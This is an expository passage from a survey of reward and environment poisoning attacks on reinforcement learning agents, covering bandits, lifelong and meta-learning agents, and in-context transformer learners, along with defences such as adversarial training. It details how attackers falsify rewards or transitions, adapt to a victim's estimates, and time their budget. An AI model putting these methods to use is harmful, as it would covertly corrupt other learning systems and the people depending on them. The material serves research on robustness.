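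Against an agent that learns step by step, the attacker must leave the target actions alone, or it will have to keep making changes after the attack has succeeded. Altering those actions as well often allows smaller individual changes, which is an advantage when the attacker edits an environment only once. Rakhsha and colleagues simulated a learner in a four-state world under two attacks, one that could alter the target actions and one that could not. The cost per step of the restricted attack fell towards zero, while the total cost of the unrestricted one grew in proportion to time.

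The attacker needs to know the true rewards and transition probabilities, but not the victim's algorithm, as long as that algorithm is no-regret. Every policy must also visit every state. Under these conditions, an attack on the rewards always has a solution, but an attack on the transitions may not. For example, if every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions can't make one policy better than another. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, the longer version of the work, combines changes to rewards and transitions, which lowers the attack cost. It also extends the results to learners that discount future rewards, including Q-learning.

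Unlike in the bandit case, the guaranteed upper bound on the attacker's cost grows with $\sqrt{T}$, because the best general regret guarantees for learners in finite environments grow at that rate.

### An attacker who can read the victim's estimates

Rakhsha and colleagues' fictitious environment stays the same throughout the attack. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Ma and colleagues let the attacker see a Q-learning agent's value estimates at every step and choose each false reward in response. They capped the size of each change at $\Delta$ and counted the steps on which the victim's estimates did not yet favour the target policy, instead of adding up the falsified reward.

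If $\Delta$ is small enough, every attack fails. Adding $\Delta$ to every reward raises an action's value by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and in the long run no sequence of changes can push an estimate further than that from its true value. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can at best push one up and the other down by this amount. The agent therefore ends up with the correct policy if

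$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, \min_s \left[ Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a) \right]$$

where $Q^*$ stands for the true action values and $\pi^*$ for the best policy. Designers could make use of this by choosing rewards that leave a wide gap between the best action and the next best. However, the theorem covers only agents that try every action in every state infinitely often and whose step size shrinks towards zero, and it says only that they recover eventually. A lifelong agent may reach the end of its task first, and the constant step size that served Abel and colleagues' agent well in a changing world falls outside the theorem.

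With a larger $\Delta$, a fixed scheme of false rewards can impose the target policy, but it may be slow, because the victim has to stumble on every state through random exploration and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack leads the victim around instead. It starts with the target state furthest from the start and sets temporary rewards that draw the victim there. Then it calculates, from the current estimates, the exact reward that will put the desired action on top after the next update. It moves on to nearer target states without disturbing those it has already dealt with. For an $\epsilon$-greedy victim, the expected number of steps off target is at most

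$$\frac{k\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{1-\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\epsilon}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon}\right)^{k} D$$

Here $k$ is the number of target states, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, $D$ measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, and $\epsilon$ is the victim's exploration rate. Because the factor in brackets is raised to the power $k$, the attack is fast only for policies with few target states. The exponent also makes the bound sensitive to exploration. With three target states, cutting the exploration rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the bracketed factor, once raised to the power $k$, 1,000 times larger. An agent that has almost stopped exploring could therefore be very slow to learn a new target policy.

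Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left-hand end whenever it gets there. Over 100,000 steps, the victim was off target for an average of 9,430 steps under the fixed attack and 30.4 under the adaptive one. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could change rewards by up to 1, while the fixed attack had a limit of 0.2. In a separate test where both had a limit of 2, the number of steps off target still grew exponentially with the length of the chain under the fixed attack, but only linearly under the adaptive one. With a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attack gained no advantage from seeing the victim's estimates. The steps off target generally came at the beginning of a run.

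### Attackers who start with no knowledge

Assuming that an attacker knows the environment is a strong assumption, and assuming that it knows the victim's estimates is even stronger. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker needs neither if it makes its victims explore for it. They consider a sequence of $L$ learners that take turns in one environment, for $T$ steps each. Their example attacker is a seller on a shopping site who posts fake purchases and reviews without knowing how the ranking system works.

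The attack, called U2, begins by replacing every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the learner does. No action is then better than any other, but the learner can find this out only by trying all of them many times. The attacker meanwhile records the true rewards and transitions, and works out which environments are consistent with them. Once few enough possibilities remain, it calculates penalties for the non-target actions that would work in all of them, and applies these to every later learner. In simplified form, the average cost per step is at most

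$$c_1\,\frac{k_0}{L} + c_2\,\frac{\text{Subopt}(T)}{T}$$

where $k_0$ is the number of learners used up in the coin-flipping phase, $\text{Subopt}(T)$ is the number of steps on which a learner still takes clearly inferior actions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the size of the rewards and penalties. The number $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$, so a long sequence of learners makes the cost of the survey negligible.

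A longer sequence doesn't reduce the other part of the cost, because every new learner explores from scratch. That part falls only if each learner stays longer. U2 is therefore the closest published attack to one on a lifelong agent with short tasks, if we treat each new learner as the same agent starting a task with no memory of the last. But U2's learners all face the same environment, so one survey is enough for the whole sequence, whereas a lifelong agent's next task could make the survey out of date. The attacker might then have to spend part of every task flipping coins to survey the environment again.

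Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, generally lacks such regret guarantees, so the evidence rests more on experiments. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) proposes an attack on deep agents that adjust their policies directly. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yinglun Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) object that this attack needs to know the victim's update rule, uses more computation than the victim, and has to see a whole batch of experience before deciding what to change. Their attacker knows only which states and actions are possible, and it neither stores past experience nor learns from it. It tries to ruin the victim's performance while limiting how many steps it alters and how much it changes each one.

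The method assumes that a deep learner in any unchanging environment will find a nearly optimal policy and mostly follow it. The attacker therefore replaces the true reward function with one that makes a bad policy look best. The attacks altered only a small fraction of the training steps, but they made the learned policies substantially worse in most tests, which covered several widely used algorithms on control problems and simulated robots. Xu, Zeng and Singh attribute this to too little sampling, because an agent under attack may settle on a bad policy before it has tried the alternatives often enough. An attacker who doesn't need to survey the environment first would be well placed to keep attacking an agent as it moves from task to task, though the method's central assumption holds only while the task stays the same.

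### Decision problems that resist cheap poisoning

Most of these results give conditions under which an attack will work. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, set out to find exactly which linear Markov decision processes an attacker can poison with little corruption and which it can't. In these processes, a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each action in each state, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. The learner estimates the weights instead of a separate value for each action, so what it learns about one action also changes its estimates of others.

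That link can stop an attacker. Suppose the delivery robot describes its north lift by the features (1, 0), its south lift by (0, 1), and a lift between them by (½, ½). Whatever weights the robot learns, its estimate for the middle lift is the average of the other two and can never exceed both. An attacker who wants the robot to prefer the middle lift can lower the recorded rewards for the other two as much as it likes, but the estimate for the middle lift will fall with them. If the robot kept a separate estimate for each lift, the same attack would be easy.

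Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a general test. It looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the largest possible advantage in every state it visits:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad \begin{cases} Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon & \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s) \\ \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta \end{cases}$$

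where $\theta$ stands for the true weights. The lower condition keeps the rewards of the target actions as they are, so that the attacker pays nothing when the victim obeys, and a further condition limits the size of the weights. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, an attacker can impose the target policy on any no-regret learner at a cost that becomes negligible relative to the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the problem is "intrinsically robust" and a successful attack costs an amount proportional to the number of episodes. The proof of robustness works by exhibiting one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, that an attacker can't poison cheaply. It leaves open the possibility that some other learner would succumb in the same problem.

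When each action in each state has its own feature, the test can reproduce the threshold above which Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack succeeds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know the weights. Its cost is roughly $T^{3/4}$ under several further assumptions about the learner and the states it visits.

They tested the theory on three simulated control problems. The attacker wanted a two-legged running robot (Half-Cheetah) to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. None of these problems is linear, so a neural network first learned features that made each one approximately linear. For each problem, they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust, and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

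| Problem | Classed as vulnerable: victim adopted the target policy | Classed as robust: victim did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicts well, but it classifies a set of learned features rather than the control problem itself. It classified the same problem as vulnerable in some training runs and robust in others, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original problem. They also measured how close a victim came to the target policy by comparing the weights of two neural networks, which only indirectly indicates how the networks behave.

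For a lifelong agent, this suggests that poisoning could take little corruption in some tasks and a great deal in others, depending on the features the agent uses. An agent that keeps its features from earlier tasks might also keep its vulnerability or resistance. In principle, an attacker could then tamper with the features in one task so that poisoning a later task takes less corruption, but nobody appears to have tried this.

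### One long task or a hundred short ones

The growth rates give a rough estimate of what a lifetime of tasks would cost an attacker. Suppose the cost of controlling an agent equals the natural logarithm of the task's length, in some unit. A single task of 100,000 steps then costs $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ units. If those steps are split into 100 tasks of 1,000 steps each, and the agent explores afresh in every one, the cost is $100 \times \ln 1{,}000 \approx 691$ units, or 60 times as much.

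The difference arises because the beginning of a task is the expensive part. In the single long task, the first 1,000 steps cost 6.9 units and the remaining 99,000 only 4.6. Dividing the lifetime into short tasks makes the attacker pay for a hundred beginnings. The ratio depends heavily on the growth rate, as the other rates in this section show:

| Cost grows with | One task of 100,000 steps | 100 tasks of 1,000 steps | Ratio |
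|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln T}$ (best attack on UCB) | 3.4 | 263 | 77 |
| $\ln T$ (Jun and colleagues' attack) | 11.5 | 691 | 60 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ (typical guarantee in finite environments) | 316 | 3,162 | 10 |
| $T^{3/4}$ (linear problem, unknown weights) | 5,623 | 17,783 | 3.2 |
| $T$ (victim explores at a constant rate) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

Only the ratios are comparable between rows, because each attack has its own constants. The rates for $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{3/4}$ are upper limits that a real attack might not reach. Attacks whose total corruption grows more slowly within one task need a larger proportional increase when the task keeps changing.

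These figures come from arithmetic, and no experiment has tested them. They assume that the agent carries no knowledge from one task to the next, that every task is equally hard to poison, and that the attacker wants control in all of them. Real lifelong agents violate the first assumption by design, and knowledge that shortens later exploration would also reduce the corruption an attacker needs. The last assumption depends on the attacker's aims, since controlling only one of the hundred tasks takes 6.9 units of corruption, less than the long task would have taken. Even the full 691 units are small when spread over 100,000 steps, so frequent task changes would increase the corruption an attack needs without necessarily making it impractical.

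### When to spend the budget

While the victim explores, it keeps trying the actions that the attacker has to penalise, so this is when the attacker must falsify rewards. The victim's estimates are also easiest to shift during this period. If the robot averages its results for each lift, one falsified record can shift the average by 0.2 on the fifth trip but by only 0.002 on the five-hundredth. Jun and colleagues saw this in their simulations with UCB, where one large early attack lowered the competing arm's average so far that the learner did not choose that arm again for many rounds.

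Suppose the attacker then stops. In the lift example, the north lift has a poisoned average of 0.5, the south lift has an average of 0.6, and unpoisoned trips in the north lift succeed 80 per cent of the time. To raise the north lift's average above 0.6, the robot needs half as many unpoisoned trips there as it has already made poisoned ones. If it explores with probability $1/t$ on trip $t$, its number of north-lift trips grows with $\ln t$, and increasing a logarithm by half means raising $t$ to the power 1.5. An attack that ends after 1,000 trips would therefore mislead the robot until about trip 32,000. In a lifetime of 1,000-trip tasks, the task would end long before the robot discovered the mistake.

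A robot that never stops exploring recovers much faster. With a constant step size of 0.1, about four trips in the north lift with uncorrupted rewards bring its estimate back above 0.6, if we ignore chance variation between deliveries. The robot takes that lift on 7.5 per cent of its trips, so recovery takes a little over 50 trips in all. Even when nobody attacks, though, it would take the slower lift on 7.5 per cent of its trips, and about 1,500 of every 100,000 parcels would arrive late when they could have been on time.

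An attacker with a limited budget would do best to use it just after a change of task, so it would have to notice the change about as quickly as the victim does. The victim's behaviour might reveal the change, since all of these attackers can see its actions. A robot that had settled on one lift and suddenly starts trying both again has probably moved to a new building.

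## An agent that learns across tasks how to explore

The estimate that attacking many short tasks takes more effort than attacking one long task assumed that the agent explores afresh in each task. A lifelong agent can instead use its earlier tasks to choose better experiments in the next one, or to run fewer. A delivery robot that does this explores its eleventh building based on its records from the first ten, some of which an attacker may have falsified.

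### An advisor for the exploratory steps

Garcia and Thomas (2019), in *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's behaviour between two policies. The exploiting policy, $\pi$, belongs to a single task. It starts from the same initial setting whenever a task begins, and any ordinary learning algorithm can train it. The exploration policy, $\mu$, which they call the advisor, serves all tasks and keeps what it has learned. In episode $i$ of a task, the agent chooses each action by

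$$a \sim \begin{cases} \mu & \text{with probability } \epsilon_i \\ \pi & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon_i \end{cases} \qquad \epsilon_i = 0.8 \times 0.995^{\,i}$$

The exploration rate starts each task at 80 per cent, halves about every 138 episodes and reaches 6.5 per cent after 500. This schedule determines when the agent explores, and the advisor chooses which actions it tries. Garcia and Thomas leave the timing of exploration to future work.

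The advisor is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and its environment contains both the task and the learner working on it. (The attacker in Xu and colleagues' experiments had the same vantage point.) A state of this larger problem consists of the learner's state in the current task, the episode number, the identity of the task, and the contents of the learner's memory. One episode for the advisor lasts for the learner's whole stay in a task. The advisor receives the same rewards as the learner and looks for

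$$\mu^* = \arg\max_\mu\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{t} R^i_t\right]$$

where $R^i_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $i$ and the average runs over tasks. An exploratory action can therefore be worth taking even if it earns nothing at the time, as long as the learner earns more in later episodes because of it. Garcia and Thomas prove that the best policy in this larger problem is the best exploration policy. Because each of the advisor's episodes is so long, they train it on a few sample tasks in parallel.

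In one experiment, the tasks were versions of pole balancing with different poles, carts and forces. After 500 rounds of training on six versions, an agent with the advisor earned roughly 30 per cent more reward over a task than one that explored at random. In another experiment, a circular creature moved by switching eight thrusters on or off, which gave it 256 possible actions. Some of these combinations are nearly useless because opposite thrusters cancel out. In five new tasks, an agent with a trained advisor chose these combinations less often than one that explored at random.

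Garcia and Thomas also compared the advisor with MAML, which uses meta-learning (as Xu's recovery method does) to find good starting weights for a policy. These are average scores on new tasks over the last 50 of 500 episodes, with PPO as the learning algorithm:

| Family of tasks | PPO alone | PPO with advisor | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, two actions | 27.9 | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Creature with thrusters | −751 | −632 | −670 |
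| Pole balancing, continuous force | 30.0 | 438.1 | 267.8 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 13.8 | 164.4 | 39.4 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | −42.8 | 83.8 | 113.3 |

The advisor helped in every family, though some scores varied widely between runs. Garcia and Thomas claim only that it makes learning faster, since an agent without it might catch up given enough time. They also checked whether the advisor had simply become a good all-purpose policy, and found that when it acted alone, it did much worse than policies trained for each task.

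In a driving simulator, the agent started from a policy that worked for one car and adapted it to eight others. For the first four cars, this took an average of 42 episodes with the advisor and 12 without it, because the advisor had not yet learned anything useful. For the last four, it took 5 episodes with the advisor and 18 without it.

All these tasks come from a fixed distribution. Khetarpal and colleagues call this meta-training, and reserve the term "lifelong" for settings where the mix of tasks can change. An advisor that has learned what to ignore in one mix might give bad advice in another, even without an attacker.

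### Leaving less to explore

An agent can also use earlier tasks to shorten later exploration. *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014) does this with options, which are ready-made sequences of behaviour such as "go to the nearest lift". It formally analyses how options affect learning speed and proposes an algorithm that looks for options that reduce the total experience an agent needs over its lifetime. But *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that options designed to speed up planning can slow learning when an agent uses them to explore at random.

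Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, assume that tasks come in a small number of types. In the first phase of its lifetime, their agent explores every task thoroughly, then groups the tasks whose measured rewards and transition probabilities nearly match. It pools the records in each group to build one model. In the second phase, it assumes that each new task belongs to one of the groups. To find out which, it tests actions for which the models predict different results and discards the models that predict badly. If the robot knows two types of building, one with a fast north lift and one with a fast south lift, it can tell which type a new building is after a few trips, without testing the corridors and ramps, which are the same in both.

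An action counts as known once the agent has tried it often enough in the current task, or once all the remaining models agree about it. This second condition is what saves exploration. The cost of learning each task from scratch grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. For an agent that has learned the types, the number of steps on which it still acts badly approaches the order of

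$$\frac{C\,D}{\Gamma^2}$$

per task, where $C$ is the number of types, $D$ is the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another, and $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference between two types. Brunskill and Li also guarantee that learning a later task won't take much longer than learning it from scratch. The guarantee assumes that tasks arrive at random, that no type is extremely rare, and that the first phase has recorded genuine experience.

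Brunskill and Li (2015), in *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that tasks arrive at random, partly because an attacker might present certain tasks early to make the agent do badly later. Before each task $t$, their new agent chooses to explore it fully with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$, and otherwise treats it as a type it has already learned. On average, the agent fully explores about 19 of its first 100 tasks and 8 of the next 100, and by task 10,000 it fully explores only one task in a hundred. The resulting excess loss grows with the square root of the number of tasks, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

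Deciding on a probe before seeing any data from the task can be worthwhile, because an agent that assumes it is in a familiar type of task may follow a policy that never reaches the states where it could find out otherwise. Brunskill and Li demonstrate this in a 5-by-5 grid with four types of task. In three types, a single corner gives a reward with probability 0.75. The fourth type has one of these familiar corners, but the opposite corner gives a reward with probability 0.99. An adversary held back the fourth type until the two-phase agent had finished its first phase, then presented it for 25 tasks in a row. The two-phase agent recognised the new type only when it happened to reach the better corner. The probing agent eventually found that corner and collected more reward.

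The adversary in this experiment changed only the order of the tasks, but this caused the two-phase agent to explore too little when exploration mattered.

Continued probing can reduce an agent's reward. In a simulation of people and a robot painting a box together, with 80 tasks and four types of user, the probing agent earned slightly more reward overall than the two-phase agent because it didn't have to complete a long first phase. After that phase, the two-phase agent earned about 2 per cent more, although Brunskill and Li don't report this difference as statistically significant.

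With the advisor, an agent explores less as each task goes on and returns to its old level of exploration in the next, but it gets better at choosing exploratory actions from one task to the next. Over its lifetime, the probing agent fully explores a shrinking share of tasks, and in the others it explores only enough to identify the type.

### Learning whether exploration pays

More recent work suggests that an agent can also learn how much to explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose actions from a record of its past actions and rewards, with no bonus for exploring. Each task stayed the same for a number of episodes before a new one replaced it. In a three-armed bandit, where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the agent scored 0.70 when tasks lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.33 when they lasted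 3, and 0.04 when they lasted 1. Cutting its memory to 32 tokens, the units in which the model reads its record, lowered the score to about zero. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that agents learn to explore if tasks recur and the agent can remember them. The scores overstate the effect of task length on exploration, since shorter tasks also leave less time to use what the agent finds by exploring. An ordinary $\epsilon$-greedy learner's score also fell, from 0.50 to −0.08, over the same range.

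*CIG* (2026) gives an agent an exploration bonus only for information it has not already gathered in the current run or in earlier ones. The method performed well even in environments with a "noisy TV", a source of endless random novelty that traps many curious agents. Some lifelong agents do not explore at all. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) reports that agents stacking blocks failed to find enough rewards by exploring one task at a time, so the experimenters collected 50,000 steps of experience per task in advance, using a planner mixed with random actions. Knowledge from earlier tasks then sped up learning in the two harder tasks. An agent trained this way learns only from the collected data, so an attacker would target that data.

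### What poisoned early tasks could leave behind

Neither Garcia and Thomas nor Brunskill and Li test an attack that falsifies rewards, so its effects on their agents can only be inferred. The advisor learns from the same rewards as the learner, so false rewards in an early building would train both. The next task resets $\pi$, which removes the damage to the learner but not to the advisor.

Suppose false records have trained the robot's advisor to suggest the north lift on 1 per cent of exploratory trips instead of half. Under Garcia and Thomas's schedule, a robot that makes one trip per episode explores on about 147 of its first 500 trips. It would try the north lift on about 73 of these with an unpoisoned advisor, but only once or twice with the poisoned one, which is too few to tell an 80 per cent success rate from 60 per cent. The damage would be smaller if the exploiting policy also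 made random choices, as PPO's does early in training, because the robot would then sometimes take the north lift on other trips.

In the driving experiment, the untrained advisor more than tripled the time needed to adjust to a new car, which gives a rough idea of the harm a bad advisor can do. The advisor was useful by the second half of the cars, suggesting that an advisor can recover. However, a poisoned advisor might avoid the action that would correct it, whereas an untrained one still tries many different actions.

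The timing of an attack on Brunskill and Li's agents would matter a great deal. If an attacker falsifies the records the first time the agent explores a type of task, the agent's only model of that type is false. With no other model to compare it with, the agent could treat the false values as known and stop testing them. The error would then last until the agent probed another task of the same type. Around the hundredth task, the agent probes about one task in ten, so the error would last for about ten visits to that type. Around the ten-thousandth task, it would last for about a hundred.

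If the agent already has an uncorrupted model of the task type, a falsified probe only adds a second model. Because the two models disagree, the agent has a reason to test the actions on which they differ and discard the false model. The attack then results in some extra exploration. Falsifications too small to make a task look like a new type might do more lasting damage, because the two-phase agent pools the records of tasks it considers alike and gives false records the same weight as genuine ones.

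An attacker might also reduce an agent's willingness to explore. If the attacker scrambled the training rewards so that nothing learned in one episode helped in the next, an agent like Rentschler and Roberts's could learn that gathering information was pointless. It would then explore too little in unpoisoned tasks where information was valuable.

### A tested attack on learning across tasks

Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the reinforcement learning version of MAML. For each training task, the learner takes a practice step from the starting weights $\theta$ and measures how well the resulting policy performs. The attacker multiplies the rewards in the practice step by a number $\delta$, which changes the learner's objective from the left-hand expression to the right-hand one:

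$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)\big)\right] \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_i\left[J_i\big(\theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla J_i(\theta)\big)\right]$$

Here $J_i$ is the expected reward in task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The learner finds weights suited to a step that has the wrong length or, if $\delta$ is negative, the wrong direction. After training, the attacker is no longer present, and the agent adapts to new tasks with unaltered rewards.

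In a navigation task, one poisoned agent searched the corner opposite its goal. The average score fell from −10.9 without an attack to −30.1 when the attacker adjusted $\delta$ only after the learner had settled, and to −298.8 when it adjusted $\delta$ continually. In the run where the agent searched the wrong corner, $\delta$ was −12.96, which reversed the sign of every practice reward and made it about 13 times as large, although Li and colleagues describe the attacker's effort as minor. In a task with a running robot, scaling the rewards by 0.967 was enough to stop one agent from learning to run forward, a surprisingly large effect for a change equivalent to shortening the practice step by 3.3 per cent.

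In navigation, the learner could protect itself by learning more slowly than the attacker. With a step size one tenth of the attacker's, it scored −11.5, close to its score without an attack.

This is good evidence that false rewards during training can spoil how an agent adapts to later, unpoisoned tasks. It applies less directly to a lifelong agent, because the learner in this study trains on batches of tasks from a fixed distribution and its starting weights don't change after training. A lifelong agent would keep updating its starting weights, so later unpoisoned tasks could repair them.

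### Correcting a poisoned estimate

To estimate how long the repair would take, suppose an agent meets a series of two-armed bandits. In every task, arm A gives an average reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.5. The agent carries its estimates from task to task as running averages. Its estimate for B is correct, but poisoned early tasks have left it with an estimate of 0.3 for A, with the weight of 100 observations. The attacker produced this estimate by removing a total of 30 units of reward from 100 trials of A.

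After $n$ honest trials of A, the estimate rises above B's if

$$\frac{100 \times 0.3 + 0.6\,n}{100 + n} > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > 200$$

The agent therefore needs two clean observations to outweigh each poisoned one. It ranks B above A, so it tries A only when it explores. If it explores on 10 per cent of steps and divides those steps evenly between the arms, it tries A on 5 per cent of all steps. It then needs about 4,000 steps to correct the ranking and loses about 380 units of reward over that period. If it explores on 1 per cent of steps, it needs about 40,000 steps and loses about 3,980 units.

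With tasks of 1,000 steps, the error would last for about four tasks at the higher exploration rate and forty at the lower one. An agent that explored less over its lifetime would take longer to correct the same error in later tasks. These figures also assume that the honest trials in each task update the estimate that the agent carries forward. If the agent began every task from the same stored estimate, 50 honest trials of A would raise the value from 0.3 to only 0.4, and the agent would discard that improvement when the task ended, so it would never correct the ranking.

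### When experience protects the agent

An agent whose early tasks were not poisoned is harder to mislead than one that starts from nothing, because an attacker has to outweigh its experience. Suppose the agent's estimate for A is 0.6, again with the weight of 100 observations, and an attacker lowers A's rewards to an average of 0.3. The estimate falls below 0.5 after 50 poisoned trials. In this example, the ranking is wrong whenever poisoned records make up more than a third of the records for A, regardless of their order.

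The order of events still affects how quickly trials accumulate. If an agent explores on 10 per cent of steps and prefers A, it takes A on 95 per cent of steps, so the attacker gets the 50 poisoned trials in about 53 steps. If the agent wrongly prefers B, it needs 4,000 steps to get the 200 honest trials of A. But when a late attack has only just reversed the ranking, one or two honest trials of A would usually restore the correct order. To make the error last, the attacker has to keep falsifying A's rewards while the agent rarely tries A.

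A sound estimate with the weight of 100 observations thus gives little protection, but the agent's experience does protect it once it has collected far more honest records than an attacker could falsify in one task. For example, an attacker that controls a single task of 1,000 steps can poison at most about 950 trials of A while the agent still prefers that arm. With more than 1,900 honest observations behind its estimate, the agent would keep the right ranking to the end of the task. Early poisoning is the greater danger when the attacker arrives before the agent has much honest experience and later tasks involve little exploration.

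Designers can't get this protection simply by giving old estimates more weight, since that would also make any early poisoning slower to correct. With 2,000 poisoned observations instead of 100, the correction would take 80,000 steps at an exploration rate of 10 per cent. The extra weight also slows the response to real changes. If A's true average fell to 0.3 in a new task, an agent with 2,000 unpoisoned observations of A would have to try A 1,000 more times before switching to B.

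## Corrupted rewards after the network's weights are frozen

An agent with frozen network weights can still adapt if it reads a record of its recent actions and rewards before each choice, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. Anyone who can falsify the rewards in that record can change what the agent does next.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović tested such attacks and a defence against them in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They say they were the first to study reward poisoning in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. But Li and colleagues had already multiplied a meta-learner's training rewards in 2022, so the claim is most defensible for rewards that an attacker corrupts after training.

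### A network that reads its own record

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) used ordinary, slow reinforcement learning to set the weights of a network with an internal memory. In a new task, the weights stayed fixed and the network learned quickly through its memory. Sasnauskas and colleagues attacked the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which keeps an explicit record instead. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced DPT in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, but is tiny by comparison.

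To train it, Lee and colleagues draw a task at random, collect a record $D$ of actions and rewards in that task (random play will do), and look up the action $a^*$ that is truly best there. They repeat this for many tasks and adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\big(a^* \mid s, D_j\big)\right]$$

where $M_\theta(a^*|s,D_j)$ is the probability that the network gives to the best action in state $s$ after reading the first $j$ entries of the record. The sum covers short records as well as long ones. After three entries nobody could know which action is best, and the network does best on this measure if it gives each action a probability equal to its chance of being the right one.

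In a new task, the record starts empty. The agent samples an action from the network's probabilities, adds the action and its reward to the record, and reads the updated record before choosing again. Its early choices vary widely, which amounts to exploration, and it settles on one action as evidence accumulates. In five-armed bandits, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling, although Lee and colleagues had never trained it to explore. At each step, Thompson sampling works out how probable each possible set of arm averages is given the rewards so far, draws one set according to those probabilities, and chooses the arm with the highest average in that set.

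Suppose a delivery robot with such a network arrives in a new building, and an attacker marks many of the north lift's on-time deliveries as late. The south lift now looks faster in the robot's record, so the network predicts that it is best, just as it would if the north lift really were slow. The network's weights haven't changed, but the robot will keep choosing the wrong lift after the attacker leaves, until accurate entries outweigh the false ones. This persistence makes the attack more like poisoning than like a test-time attack such as swapping the lifts' barcodes.

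### What the attacker can change

At every step, with probability $\varepsilon$, the agent receives a false reward instead of the true one. The attacker knows the state, the action and the true reward. The agent sees only a single number and cannot tell whether it is genuine. The attacker tries to make the agent's true reward as low as possible and has no target policy.

The simpler attackers in the bandit experiments add a fixed shift $\phi_i$ whenever they tamper with a reward from arm $i$. They look for the shifts that maximise

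$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bar{r}_h\right] \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi\|_2 - B\big)$$

where $\bar{r}_h$ is the true reward at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, $B$ is the budget, and $\|\phi\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The budget is soft. With $\lambda = 10$, as in the experiments, an attacker gains by exceeding it whenever an extra unit of shift costs the victim more than 10 units of reward.

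The main bandit tests use $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $B = 3$, which favours the attacker. The arms' true averages lie between 0 and 1. An attacker that uses its whole budget on the best arm can subtract 3 from 40 per cent of that arm's rewards, which lowers its apparent average by 1.2, to below 0. The budget limits the size of the shifts but not their number, so an attacker falsifies about 200 of 500 rewards regardless of how well the attack is going. Totals from these tests are therefore not comparable with those in bandit attack theory, where a successful attacker has less and less to falsify.

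These attackers are non-adaptive, meaning they treat an arm the same way regardless of what has happened so far. An adaptive attacker is itself a transformer that reads the victim's past actions and true rewards before choosing the next false reward.

### Practice against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues defend the agent by training it against attackers that improve as it does. They start from an ordinary DPT and draw 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the agent plays all the tasks while the attackers falsify its rewards. The attackers then adjust their shifts to lower the agent's true reward further, and the network's weights change so that it better predicts the truly best action from the falsified record. After the last round, the researchers freeze the weights, call the result AT-DPT, and test it against unfamiliar attackers from a separate training run.

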